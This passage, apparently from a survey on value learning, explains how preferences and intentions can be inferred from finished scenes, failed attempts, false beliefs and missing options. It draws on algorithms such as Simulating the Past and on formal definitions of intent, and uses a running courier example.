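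Tian and colleagues then gave one of the models examples of bad attempts. Written descriptions made little difference. Videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of those failures improved it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. The researchers accept that missing information about force and touch limits the models, but point out that people could judge these attempts without it. Much of the relevant detail was therefore visible, but the models hadn't learned that it mattered.

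The differences between human and robot bodies are a reason to leave grips, reaches and speeds out of a reward, but not to leave out asking for a key, which a robot with a loudspeaker can do as well as a courier can. Verghese and Atkeson's reward leaves out both because it scores only the motion of objects.

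## Inferring preferences from a single finished scene

A single scene shows only where objects ended up, so a learner has to infer the movements that a video would have shown, as well as the actions behind them. Shah and colleagues, who gave the example of the full apple basket, argue that such a scene is still informative because people have been living in it. Their main concern is what a robot should leave alone. Someone who sends a robot across a room rarely thinks to add that it shouldn't break an intact vase on the way. But the vase's condition suggests that people want it unbroken, since it is intact partly because the people who live there have walked round it.

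### Adding up the possible pasts

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that one demonstrator, Alice, acted for a known number of steps before the robot arrived, and that she followed the noisy-choice model. The probability of the scene s₀ under a reward r is then

P(s₀|r) = Σ P(past|r), summed over every sequence of states and actions that ends in s₀.

The probability of a past is the probability of its first state, multiplied by the probability of each action under Alice's policy and of each result under the transition law. The algorithm looks for the reward that makes the scene most likely:

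1. It starts with a guess at the reward.
2. It works out how probable each past is, given the scene and the guess.
3. For each past, it finds the change in the reward that would make Alice's actions more likely, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would if that past were a recording.
4. It averages these changes, giving more weight to the more probable pasts, adjusts the guess and goes back to step 2.

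The reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the number of broken vases, so the algorithm has to learn only one weight per feature. Like any reward that depends only on the state, it can't score asking for the courier's key higher than taking it if the scene shows only where the parcel is.

An intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose, for illustration, that she would knock it over on half of her walks across the room if she didn't care, and on 1% if she did. After one walk, the vase is about twice as likely to be intact if she cares (0.99 against 0.5). After ten walks, it is over 900 times as likely. A broken vase stays broken, so one glance at the end gives information about all ten walks.

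The inferred reward usually rates the existing scene above all others, so a robot guided by it alone would do nothing if that were an option. Shah and colleagues therefore add it to a reward for carrying out the robot's instructions, and tune the balance between the two.

### A vase, a train, some apples and some batteries

The tests use small grids in which the robot's instructions leave something out.

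The robot has to reach a purple door, and the shortest route goes over a vase. Alice crossed the room without breaking the vase, so the algorithm gives broken vases a negative weight and the robot goes around it. The algorithm also gives carpets a small positive weight because most of Alice's likely routes cross one, though she may never have noticed it.

A toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. Broken trains get a negative weight for the same reason as broken vases. The train's position gets no weight even though it keeps changing, because a preference about it wouldn't help to explain the scene.

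In the apples example, the robot has no instructions. The basket started empty and now holds two apples. The algorithm gives apples in the basket a positive weight, apples on trees a negative weight, and carrying an apple a small positive weight. The robot goes on picking apples, as it should. But the weights on carrying apples and on apples left on trees are probably by-products, since anyone who fills a basket also carries apples and empties the trees.

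In the battery version of the scene, the train stops after ten steps unless it gets a new battery. One of the two spare batteries is gone, and the train is running. The algorithm infers that Alice wants the train to run and dislikes batteries. These two preferences are almost indistinguishable, because putting a battery in the train satisfies both. The robot still does the right thing, since in this world it uses up batteries by powering the train. In a house with a dustbin, an inferred dislike of batteries could lead the robot to throw them away.

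In the distant-vase example, the vase is nowhere near Alice's route but stands in the robot's way. Alice would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm gives broken vases a weight close to zero and the robot breaks it. More walks along the same route wouldn't help, because the scene contains no evidence about harms that nobody came near causing.

Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with a robot that only follows its instructions and with two robots that also follow a general rule for avoiding side effects. One robot's rule penalizes any change to the scene's features, and the other's penalizes making states harder to reach than they would be if the robot had done nothing.

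| Scene | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost states | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | fails | works | works | works |
| Toy train | fails | fails | works | works |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Batteries, told to keep the train running | works | works if the penalty is small | works if the penalty is small | works |
| Batteries, not told | fails | fails | fails | works |
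| Distant vase | fails | works | works | fails |

The robot that avoids all change breaks the toy train immediately, since a broken train stays where it is. Both general penalties also stop the robot from using a battery when nobody has told it to. But they protect the distant vase, because they work even if nobody has walked past it. A cautious designer would probably want to combine these penalties with inferred preferences. The researchers built these scenes to show the algorithm's properties, including one scene where the algorithm fails, so the table doesn't measure how often it would work in a real house.

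### Where Alice began and how long she had

In these tests the algorithm knew where Alice had started. When Shah and colleagues had it treat every starting state as equally likely, most of the inferred weights became smaller, and it no longer mistakenly inferred that Alice liked carpets. The robot also stopped breaking the distant vase. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route would have gone over that vase, so finding it unbroken was now evidence that she cared about it.

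This result is better, but the reason for it is doubtful. Alice never had that chance to break the vase, and the robot spared it only because the algorithm didn't account for this. The error also helps only if the vase is worth keeping. An observer who wrongly thinks that Alice often passed a heap of rubbish will conclude that she wants it left there.

The assumed length of the past matters too. If it is much too short, Alice's few actions could have served many aims, so the algorithm learns little. If it is too long, the algorithm still learns what to avoid but gets worse at learning what to do. For example, it infers that someone who picked two apples in 100 steps didn't want apples very much.

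The courier's parcel shows the same effect. Suppose one courier tries to deliver it at every chance, while another picks at random between asking, taking and waiting. With one chance, the parcel gets inside with probability 0.9 for the first courier and 0.6 for the second, so finding it inside favours the first by 1.5 to 1. With five chances, the probabilities rise to 0.99999 and 0.990, so finding it inside hardly favours either. Finding it still outside after five chances would favour the second courier by about 1,000 to 1. An observer who sees only the final scene therefore has to know how many chances there were to judge which courier is more likely.

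### Sampling the past instead of listing it

The exact sum is practical only in a world small enough for a computer to go through every state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum with a sample of pasts, which makes the method usable with simulated bodies that move continuously. One model learns to predict which action probably came last, assuming the current guess at the reward is right. Another learns to predict the previous state from that action and the present state. Alternating between them produces a past one step at a time, working backwards from the scene.

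The program then runs forwards from the start of each simulated past, using a policy trained on the current guess. Features that are more common in the backward runs gain weight, and features that are more common in the forward runs lose weight. If the guess is that Alice likes broken vases, the forward runs break the vase. The vase stays whole in the backward runs because they start from an intact vase, so the weight on broken vases falls.

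This removes some of the earlier assumptions but not others:

| Assumption | 2019 algorithm | 2021 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| How the world works | known transition law | simulator |
| Number of possible pasts | small enough to add up exactly | no limit, since it uses a sample |
| Features | chosen by hand | learned from recorded movement, except in the small grids |
| Starting state | known, or a prior over states | not used |
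| Length of the past | fixed in advance | increases from 1 step to 10 |
| Form of the reward | weighted sum of state features | the same |
| Who shaped the scene | one person following the noisy-choice model | the same |

With the original hand-chosen features, the new version behaved like the old one in all the small grids. For the larger tests, Lindner and colleagues trained programs to balance a pole, run and hop, then gave the algorithm a single state from each program's performance. They compared it with a simpler method that rewards any state resembling the one it saw, and with GAIL, which also received the action taken in that state and the state that followed. These are average scores over three runs:

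| Task | Trained on the true reward | Simulating the past | Resembling the scene | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hop, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Learning any useful behaviour from a single state is impressive, but the past contributed little to the running and hopping. A state here includes the speed of each joint, which a photograph lacks, so a running body can be recognised without any history. In the pole-balancing task, the spread between runs suggests that the algorithm succeeded once and failed twice.

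Simulating the past did help with less obvious aims. In the battery scene, the resemblance method inferred that the robot should not use up batteries, because the scene still contained a battery. When the state came from a simulated animal balancing on its front leg, only the full algorithm and GAIL learned anything like the original skill. The researchers judged this by watching videos, after an attempt to measure the similarity was inconclusive.

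Some of the failures matter more for learning values than the scores do. When Lindner and colleagues trained new policies for longer on the rewards inferred from the jumping and balancing skills, the behaviour got worse, with erratic jumps, falls and forward flips. So a reward can be good enough to guide a little training but still be bad to maximise. Replacing the simulator with a learned model produced behaviour that worked only inside that model. Simulating 30 steps into the past, which is still much shorter than the history of a lived-in kitchen, gave worse results than simulating 10, probably because errors in the backward model accumulated.

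Neither version can learn about preferences that people satisfy without effort. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which everybody wants but nobody has to arrange. People may also make no effort for other reasons, and Lindner and colleagues point out that Bob's room may be messy only because he has been too busy to clean it. Most rooms are also the work of several people who get in each other's way, but both algorithms would attribute the result to one person.

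### Tidying a stranger's shelves

*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) describes a more direct method, intended for robots that tidy homes. The researchers hired 72 people online to arrange household objects in pantries, fridges, cabinets and other furniture, and collected six arrangements from each person, covering 93 kinds of object. Their system uses a language model to summarise where a person puts things, then places new objects to match. Systems that used both a person's earlier arrangements and the objects already on the shelves did better than systems that used only one.

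The workers had been asked to put things where they belonged, so every placement was a choice, and the method can infer their preferences without simulating the past. A real shelf also holds things that someone put down without thinking about where they belonged. Even in this tidy setting, the workers were less consistent than the written rules earlier researchers had used to imitate people's preferences. For example, one person put the peanut butter on different shelves at different times.

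A scene can be a poor guide to what a robot may touch. *EgoAsk* (2026) notes that ownership limits what a robot may do with an object, and describes methods that learn who owns an object by identifying people and what they carry. These methods depend on watching people, and a photograph of an umbrella stand doesn't show who owns the umbrellas.

*Inferring Past Human Actions in Homes with Abductive Reasoning* (2022) addresses the narrower task of identifying, from one image of a home, the actions a person has already carried out. A system that does this could supply some of the actions that reward inference needs, but only those that leave visible evidence.

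### Cookie crumbs and unfinished words

People routinely make inferences like this. To test how, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed participants pictures of a small room containing up to three doors, a possible goal in each of three corners, and a pile of cookie crumbs. Participants had to say which door someone had entered through and which corner the person was heading for.

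The researchers' model has the same structure as Shah and colleagues' sum, with goals in place of rewards. It adds up the paths that lead from each door to each corner and pass through the crumbs, giving more weight to efficient paths. It also assumes that the crumbs were equally likely to fall anywhere along a path, so a given square on a four-step path is twice as likely to have them as one on an eight-step path.

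Across 23 rooms, the judgements of 40 participants correlated with the model's at 0.94. A rival model based on distances and the number of doors reached only 0.49 for the goals, even though it was fitted to the participants' answers. In another experiment, 160 people also saw where the person had gone on nine earlier visits, and the correlation was 0.91. A third group of 40 drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and corners on their paths correlated at 0.89 with the first group's judgements, which is good evidence that people reconstruct what happened.

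Judgments were harder to model when the task was to tell from two piles of crumbs whether one or two people had been in the room. The correlation for this task was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91).

These figures measure people's agreement with a model. They can't show that people were right, because nobody had walked through the rooms. The instructions also told participants that somebody had been there and had gone straight to one of the corners, both of which an observer of a real scene has to guess.

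The model was also slow. It needed more than 300,000 simulated paths for each possible goal, and most of them missed the crumbs. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, got comparable results from ten. They borrowed a method from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most of the light leaving a lamp never reaches the camera. Their algorithm starts from the observed state and works backwards, so every path it simulates includes that state.

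This made harder puzzles possible. In one, a fire alarm interrupts someone who is stacking six lettered blocks to spell a word, and the observer has to guess the word and which blocks the person touched. The researchers recruited 200 participants for each experiment and report strong correlations between the participants' judgements and the algorithm's. With ten samples in the blocks puzzle, the algorithm's average distance from its own final answer was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.99 for the older method.

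Chandra and colleagues also drop two of Shah and colleagues' assumptions, that the person acted for a fixed length of time and that the scene shows the end of that activity. The second assumption can cause mistakes in a busy house, where an observer who sees a half-baked cake and assumes the work is finished may conclude that somebody wants flour on the worktop. But Chandra and colleagues' algorithm has to score every possible goal, which is easy for three gems or a list of words and much harder for everything a household might care about.

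People also use knowledge that none of these models includes. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), in *Traces of Our Past*, review evidence that children can look at a dresser with some drawers open and infer whether someone knew where to find what they wanted. They also describe how people use objects to send messages, such as leaving a small item on a seat to show that the seat is taken. The item doesn't block the seat, so it works only because others understand why it is there.

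An algorithm that reconstructs only physical events could work out that somebody put a coat on a chair, and might infer a preference for coats on chairs. Similarly, a "please ask first" note on the neighbour's key hook would be the best evidence in the scene about how people want the courier to get the key, but only for an observer who can read it.

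## Results shaped by luck, false belief and missing options

An observer who works out exactly what happened at the gate can still be wrong about what the courier wanted. People often end up with results they didn't choose, because an attempt failed by chance, they were mistaken about the facts, or a better option wasn't open to them. Recording their actions helps the observer avoid some of these errors much more than others.

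### Failed attempts

The courier waits on 20% of days and tries to deliver but fails on another 8%, so the parcel stays outside on 28% of days. On about 29% of those days (0.08/0.28), the courier was trying to deliver it. An observer who assumes the courier chose each result will count these failed attempts as evidence that the courier didn't want to deliver.

An observer who knows that attempts succeed 90% of the time can work out how often the courier tries, but still can't tell on which days an attempt failed. An observer who doesn't know the success rate can even get the direction of the preference wrong. Suppose the lock becomes so stiff that only half of all attempts succeed. The same courier, trying as often as before, now delivers 40% of parcels. If the observer treats results as choices and uses the noisy-choice model with λ = 1, the value of a delivered parcel comes out at ln(0.40/0.60)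 ≈ −0.41 points compared with an undelivered one, so the courier seems to prefer leaving parcels in the street.

The first maximum-entropy method of inverse reinforcement learning, from 2008, had a related flaw. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it did not separate randomness in a person's choices from randomness in the world, which biased it towards risk-seeking. The bias can be large. Suppose someone can have 10 points for certain or a ticket with a 1% chance of a prize, and takes the ticket half the time. The ticket must then be worth 10 points on average, so the prize is worth 1,000. A model that weights each whole sequence of events by its probability times the exponential of its reward would instead value the ticket at ln(0.01 × exp(x) + 0.99), where x is the value of the prize. That equals 10 when x is about 14.6, so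 the model would underestimate the prize almost seventyfold. A 2010 version of the method corrected this by counting only the randomness in the choices.

### Copying lucky bets

A log of the courier's actions would show which days were failed attempts. But luck can still mislead a learner that has the actions, if it learns mainly from the good results. One popular method trains an agent to predict each recorded action from the state and the result that followed. Users then ask the agent for a good result, and it takes the action that usually came before results like that.

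Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails. In their example, the data come from an agent that picks at random among three actions. One always earns 1 point. Another is a bet that earns 1 point half the time and loses 6 points otherwise, so it averages −2.5. The third is also a bad bet, but never earns exactly 1 point. Among the runs that earned 1 point, two thirds took the safe action and one third won the bet. A learner asked for 1 point copies that mixture and earns (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17 on average, although the safe action would have earned 1 point every time.

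Selecting the good results throws away the lost bets, so in the remaining data the bet always wins. More data can't help, because the proportions of won and lost bets stay the same. When Paster and colleagues trained a learner that selects results this way on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, it did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 250,000.

They also prove that, with unlimited data, the learner reliably achieves the requested result exactly when knowing that result wouldn't help anyone predict the next state, given everything that had happened so far and the action just taken. Earning 1 point fails this test because knowing that a gambler earned 1 point reveals that the bet paid off.

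Their repair has three steps:

1. A model sorts the recorded runs into groups. Training pushes it to choose groups that help predict the agent's actions but don't help predict how the world responds.
2. Each run gets the average result of its group as a label, in place of its own result.
3. The learner trains as before, using these averages.

In the gambling example, each group could contain the runs with the same action. A winning bet then gets the label −2.5, and a learner asked for 1 point takes the safe action. In the experiments, the repaired method earned the full 1 point, compared with −0.02 for the original method. It also reached the target tile in 81% of games of 2048, compared with 57% for the original.

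*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar fix. In its example, a learner chooses between a sure 10 points and a 1% chance of 100. If asked for the best result on record, the learner takes the gamble, which is worth 1 point on average. The fix gives the learner a code that summarises the rest of each run, and requires that the code carry no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and present action provide. The paper proves that, under this constraint, the average result predicted from a code is the average the agent will get, provided that the data reflect the environment and the models fit perfectly.

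Both repairs identify luck as whatever remains unpredictable once the action is known, so both need the actions. In the parcel record, a failed attempt looks the same as a day of waiting, and no grouping of the runs can separate them. (Comparing several couriers can, under the conditions that Schur sets out.)

### A partial defence of copying success

People continue to train agents by copying successes, and often get good results. Developers of language models, for example, fine-tune them on their own highest-scoring answers. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains why this is safer than the gambling example suggests. He considers results that are either successes or failures, and a learner that copies the actions from successful runs exactly. Its probability of taking action a is

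π₊(a|s) = π(a|s) × Q(s,a)/V(s).

Q(s,a) is the chance of eventual success after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average chance in that state, both under the original policy. Actions that succeed more often than average become more likely and the others less likely, so the success rate can't fall. For a single decision, the proportional gain in the success rate equals the variance of Q divided by the square of its mean.

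A learner that copied only the courier's successful days would ask 98.75% of the time, take the key 1.25% of the time and never wait. Its success rate would be 90%, a quarter higher than the courier's 72%. The formula gives the same increase, since the variance of Q (0.1296) divided by the squared mean (0.5184) is 0.25.

When this method fails, it hardly changes anything. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and appear equally often in the data, copying successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, while always choosing the better action would raise it to 50.5%.

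A test by Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues also fits this account, although they present it as a failure. In one version, the better of two actions succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while the worse one succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Both actions therefore produce the same number of successes, so the learner chooses between them at random. It succeeds 50% of the time, far below the possible 90% but far above the 18% in the data.

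Russo's guarantee does not apply when someone counts only unusually high scores as successes but cares about the average score. He shows that a moderately high threshold can speed up improvement because it distinguishes reliably good actions more clearly. A very high threshold favours volatile actions that occasionally produce a huge score. Russo writes that an imitator can copy those actions but "cannot re-create the luck" behind the high scores.

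The guarantee also covers only the success rate, by whatever definition of success someone has chosen. The learner that copies the courier's good days never waits. If the courier waited because the neighbour was asleep, the learner no longer takes that into account. It also takes the key a quarter more often than the courier did. Seeing the actions can therefore correct errors caused by luck, but only if the learner studies the failures as well as the successes.

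### Closed cafés and ineffective drugs

Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours will look for another reason for the trip, such as wanting a walk. In another of their examples, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. These explanations imply different preferences, even though the person takes the same pill in each case.

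They also describe a person who keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. From a complete log of keystrokes, an algorithm could conclude that the person intends to reset passwords. Missing actions can't cause this error, because the log contains every action.

The courier's case is similar. With the full policy, an observer who knew the transition law could calculate that the courier prefers asking to taking by 4.37 points. That calculation assumed that the courier knew the transition law too. If the courier may be mistaken, then with λ = 1,

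ln(π(ask)/π(take)) = r(ask) − r(take) + γ × (b(ask) − b(take)) × (V(inside) − V(outside)).

Here b(ask) and b(take) are the courier's own estimates of the chance that each action will get the parcel inside. When both are 0.9, the last term is zero and the whole 4.37 comes from preference. But the courier might instead dislike asking and taking equally, and wrongly believe that the key works only with a code that the neighbour gives to people who ask. Then b(take) is zero. If γ = 0.5 and having the parcel inside is worth 9.7 points more to the courier than having it outside, the last term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 9.7 ≈ 4.37. This courier has no scruples about taking keys, yet asks 79 times as often as they take, just as a courier with scruples would. The two couriers would behave very differently after learning that there is no code.

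Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust describe as a strong assumption. They calculate that a problem with two states and three actions in each has 17 unknown numbers (rewards, beliefs and a discount factor), while a fully known policy gives only four numbers from which to work them out. In the few activities where the reward is obvious, researchers can fix the rewards instead and solve for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With this assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could estimate how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

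### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

An observer who knows neither a person's preferences nor their beliefs can estimate both at once. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that does this for people choosing where to eat. Each candidate explanation specifies how much the person likes each restaurant, which restaurants they think are open, how noisy their choices are, and how they weigh the present against the future. The model calculates how probable the person's route would be under each explanation and combines this with the explanation's prior probability.

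The model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward after a delay d is divided by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. In one scene, a person heading for a vegetarian café takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up there instead. One explanation the model allows is that the person prefers the café but didn't foresee the temptation. In another scene, a person reaches the café by a longer route, which avoids the doughnut shop but passes a closed noodle shop. This person may be avoiding temptation, or may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open.

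Evans and colleagues compared the model's explanations with people's. They asked 71 people to explain one of the two routes in their own words, and the model and the people agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation for each. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the vegetarian café once, and 54% (±7 points) judged that the person preferred the café. The model assigned this a probability of 59%. A model that did not allow for inconsistency over time inferred a preference for doughnuts, because they were the more frequent choice.

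The agreement on explanations is encouraging, but the 54% is weak evidence because it is within the margin of error of an even split. None of these comparisons can show that the judges or the model were right, since the diners were invented. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

Modelling a bias can still prevent a serious misreading. Steinhardt and Evans describe a simulation in which someone has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Two models use a full record of the person's actions so far to estimate whether the person cares about the task. The first assumes rational choice with some noise. After six days, it gives a very high probability that the person doesn't care. Once the task is done, it attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. The second allows for hyperbolic discounting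 and never gives a high probability that the person doesn't care.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, apply the same idea to beliefs about how actions work. Someone who steers badly may be steering correctly for the way they think the vehicle responds. The method estimates the person's internal model of the controls from their behaviour and uses it to infer what they are trying to do. The paper reports more accurate inferences in simulations and in a small study with 12 participants.

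Seeing actions helps with false beliefs but doesn't fully solve the problem. A record of results might show only that a person was at home in the evening without a coffee. A record of actions would also show that they walked to the café and perhaps tried the locked door. What they do after discovering their mistake is even better evidence. Someone who wanted coffee will probably look for another café, while someone who wanted a walk may keep going.

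### Options the person never had

Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer who wrongly thinks someone could have done something may infer that the person strongly prefers not to do it. Suppose the neighbour goes away for 20 days with the key, so the courier can only wait. An observer who believes the courier could have asked sees 20 refusals to ask. To this observer, a courier who strongly prefers waiting is about a million times (2²⁰) as likely as one who is indifferent between waiting and asking, and every further day doubles those odds.

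Smaller gaps cause errors that are harder to notice. The original courier waits on 20% of days. If the neighbour was out and the key was gone on all of those days, the courier has never chosen to wait. An observer who doesn't know this will calculate that the courier values asking only ln(0.79/0.20) ≈ 1.37 points more than waiting, when the true difference could be many times larger.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied such errors systematically in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. The shopper could not have chosen the cheap pack without seeing it, but a robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer a preference for flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

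They simulated people choosing routes across grids with patches of lava, and gave the robot a wrong list of the routes each person could have taken. They measured how much reward the robot lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one. The median loss was zero in every class of error, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. But one class had an average loss of 2.06 and a worst case of 24.7, while the two most similar classes averaged 0.23 and about zero.

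The most harmful errors occur when the robot's list of options leaves out the bad ones the person rejected and includes better ones the person never had. For example, a person might have only two routes, both long and full of lava, and take the slightly better one. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, the person seems to have picked the worst route. The robot then concludes that the person likes lava and long journeys, when they actually dislike both.

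Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of assumed options. A long list is more likely to include whatever the person rejected, so the choice is less likely to look like the worst one possible. This is sensible protection against that extreme case, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's list was already too long. Freedman and colleagues drew most of their lists at random, so their experiments can't measure how often each kind of error would arise with real people.

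Seeing the action usually doesn't help with this problem, because a log of what someone did doesn't include what they could have done. The exception is an action the observer had thought impossible. If the courier climbs over the gate, the observer learns that the assumed list of options was incomplete. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on some safe default behaviour in such cases. Seeing the action doesn't reveal the opposite error, where the list includes an option that was never available.

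A fuller record of the circumstances would help more than a log of the courier's actions. An unanswered knock would reveal that the neighbour was out, but a courier who already knew that wouldn't knock. Even a perfect log then wouldn't show where the neighbour was, which the observer would need to know.

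## Telling intended results from side effects

Suppose an observer knows that the courier took the key without asking, what the courier believed, and what else the courier could have done. The parcel is now inside, but the neighbour has come home to find the key gone and can't get in. The observer still has to work out which of these results the courier wanted. An observer who gets this wrong might infer that the courier values locking people out.

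### Ends, means and side effects

A person intends a result as an *end* if they act in order to bring it about, and as a *means* if they bring it about for the sake of something else. A *side effect* is a result they neither aimed at nor needed, even if they foresaw it. An ordinary courier who takes the key intends the delivery as an end and having the key as a means. The neighbour's trouble is a side effect, which the courier may foresee.

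*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses a definition of intention from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A quick test is whether the person would consider the action a failure without the result. The courier would consider it a failure if the parcel stayed outside, but not if the neighbour turned out to have a spare key.

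The distinction between intended results and side effects has proved difficult to formalize. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that intention has no agreed formal definition, and that a leading textbook calls the attempt to write one "the road to hell". *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) discusses a recurring problem with logics of intention, which tend to count too many consequences of an intended result as intended too.

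### Guaranteeing the result

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask what a person would do if the result were going to happen anyway. They assume that the person maximises expected utility, the average value to them of what might happen. A person intends to affect some variables O by doing a if there is a set O′ that includes O and satisfies

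E[U(a)] ≤ max E[U(a′; O′ ← O′(a))], taking the maximum over the alternatives a′,

and no smaller part of O′ satisfies it. The left side is the expected utility of doing a. The right side is the expected utility of the best alternative when the variables in O′ keep the values they would have had under a. In words, once O′ is guaranteed, the person has no reason left to prefer a.

Suppose a courier values a delivery at 10 points, a locked-out neighbour at −2 and the bother of taking the key at −1. Assume the courier always makes the delivery once they have the key, however they got it. The courier can take the key, for a total of 7 points, or wait.

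| Guaranteed while the courier waits | Value of waiting | At least 7? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | no |
| Parcel inside | 10 | yes |
| Courier has the key | 8 | yes |
| Neighbour locked out | −2 | no |

The courier therefore intends the delivery and having the key, but not the neighbour's trouble. Guaranteeing both the delivery and the trouble would also make waiting good enough, but the trouble contributes nothing to that, so the rule against unnecessary variables excludes it.

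A second courier has a grudge, doesn't care about the parcel, and values locking the neighbour out at 10 points. Taking the key is worth 9 points to this courier, and only a guarantee that covers the lock-out would make waiting as good. The two couriers do the same thing with the same results, but one intends the delivery and the other intends the lock-out. A third courier might value both results at 10 points each. Guaranteeing either one alone wouldn't stop this courier from taking the key, but guaranteeing both would, which is why the definition allows a larger set O′.

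A person can intend to affect something without intending the particular result that follows. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation goes badly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the intended result must have the highest expected utility of all the results the person thinks possible.

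Which results count as intended also depends on which alternatives the observer considers. In another of their examples, someone can save two people and ruin a new pair of shoes, save one other person and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. Suppose they save the one. If the observer compares that choice only with doing nothing, they intend to save that person. If the comparison includes saving two, they also intend to protect their shoes. An observer with the wrong list of options can therefore misjudge intentions as well as preferences.

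### When chance produces the best result

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the idea of a guarantee but apply it only in some circumstances. They call each way that chance events could turn out a setting. An agent following policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of O in a given setting if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[U(π)] ≤ E[U(π′; Y ← Y(π) in W)].

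Y is a set of variables that includes O, and W lists the settings in which each variable keeps the value it would have had under π. The given setting must be on the list for every variable in O, and neither Y nor W may include anything unnecessary.

Ward and colleagues compare the two definitions on a program that recommends videos and earns more the longer the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. Suppose this happens on 20% of evenings and produces eight hours of viewing whichever video the program recommends. On the other evenings, an addictive video produces one hour and a dull one produces none. Recommending the addictive video then yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 hours on average, and recommending the dull one yields 1.6.

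If the viewing time were guaranteed, the dull video would be just as good, so under both definitions the program intends to affect how long the user watches. But under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the intended result is the best possible one, eight hours of viewing by someone asleep, which the program has no influence over. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, guaranteeing the viewing time only on evenings when the user is awake brings the dull video up to 2.4 hours, so the guarantee doesn't need to cover evenings when the user is asleep. The program therefore intends the one hour of viewing that it actually causes.

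Ward and colleagues' answer is clearly better here. They also prove that, under their definition, an agent can intentionally cause only outcomes it believes its decision causes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner were aware of a related problem, and remark that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes, but does not intend, to win the jackpot.

### Necessary means and foreseen harm

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on criminal law and requires "means-end consistency". If a person intends an end, and their actions must first bring about some intermediate result, they intend that result too. This matters when someone tries to escape blame by saying that a harm was only a step towards something else. An English court applied the rule to a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. He intended to corrupt an official, even if his purpose was admirable.

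Under this rule, the courier who takes the key intends to have it, because the delivery requires it. The neighbour's lack of consent isn't necessary, though, since the parcel would also get inside if the neighbour had agreed. So even a courier who knowingly takes the key without permission may not intend to act against the neighbour's wishes.

The law has a separate category for such results, called *oblique intent*. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, also from 2021, Ashton considers a plane's owner who puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. The owner values the payout at 100 points, a day of shopping instead at 1, and the passengers' deaths at k, a negative number. Planting the bomb is worth 100 + k. If the passengers were going to die anyway, shopping would be worth 1 + k, so the owner would still plant the bomb. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's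 test, the owner intends the payout but not the deaths.

English law can still treat this as murder, because the owner knew that the deaths were virtually certain. Ashton counts a side effect as obliquely intended if, by the person's own estimate, its probability given the action exceeds some threshold C, or if

P(side effect | action, intended result) > C.

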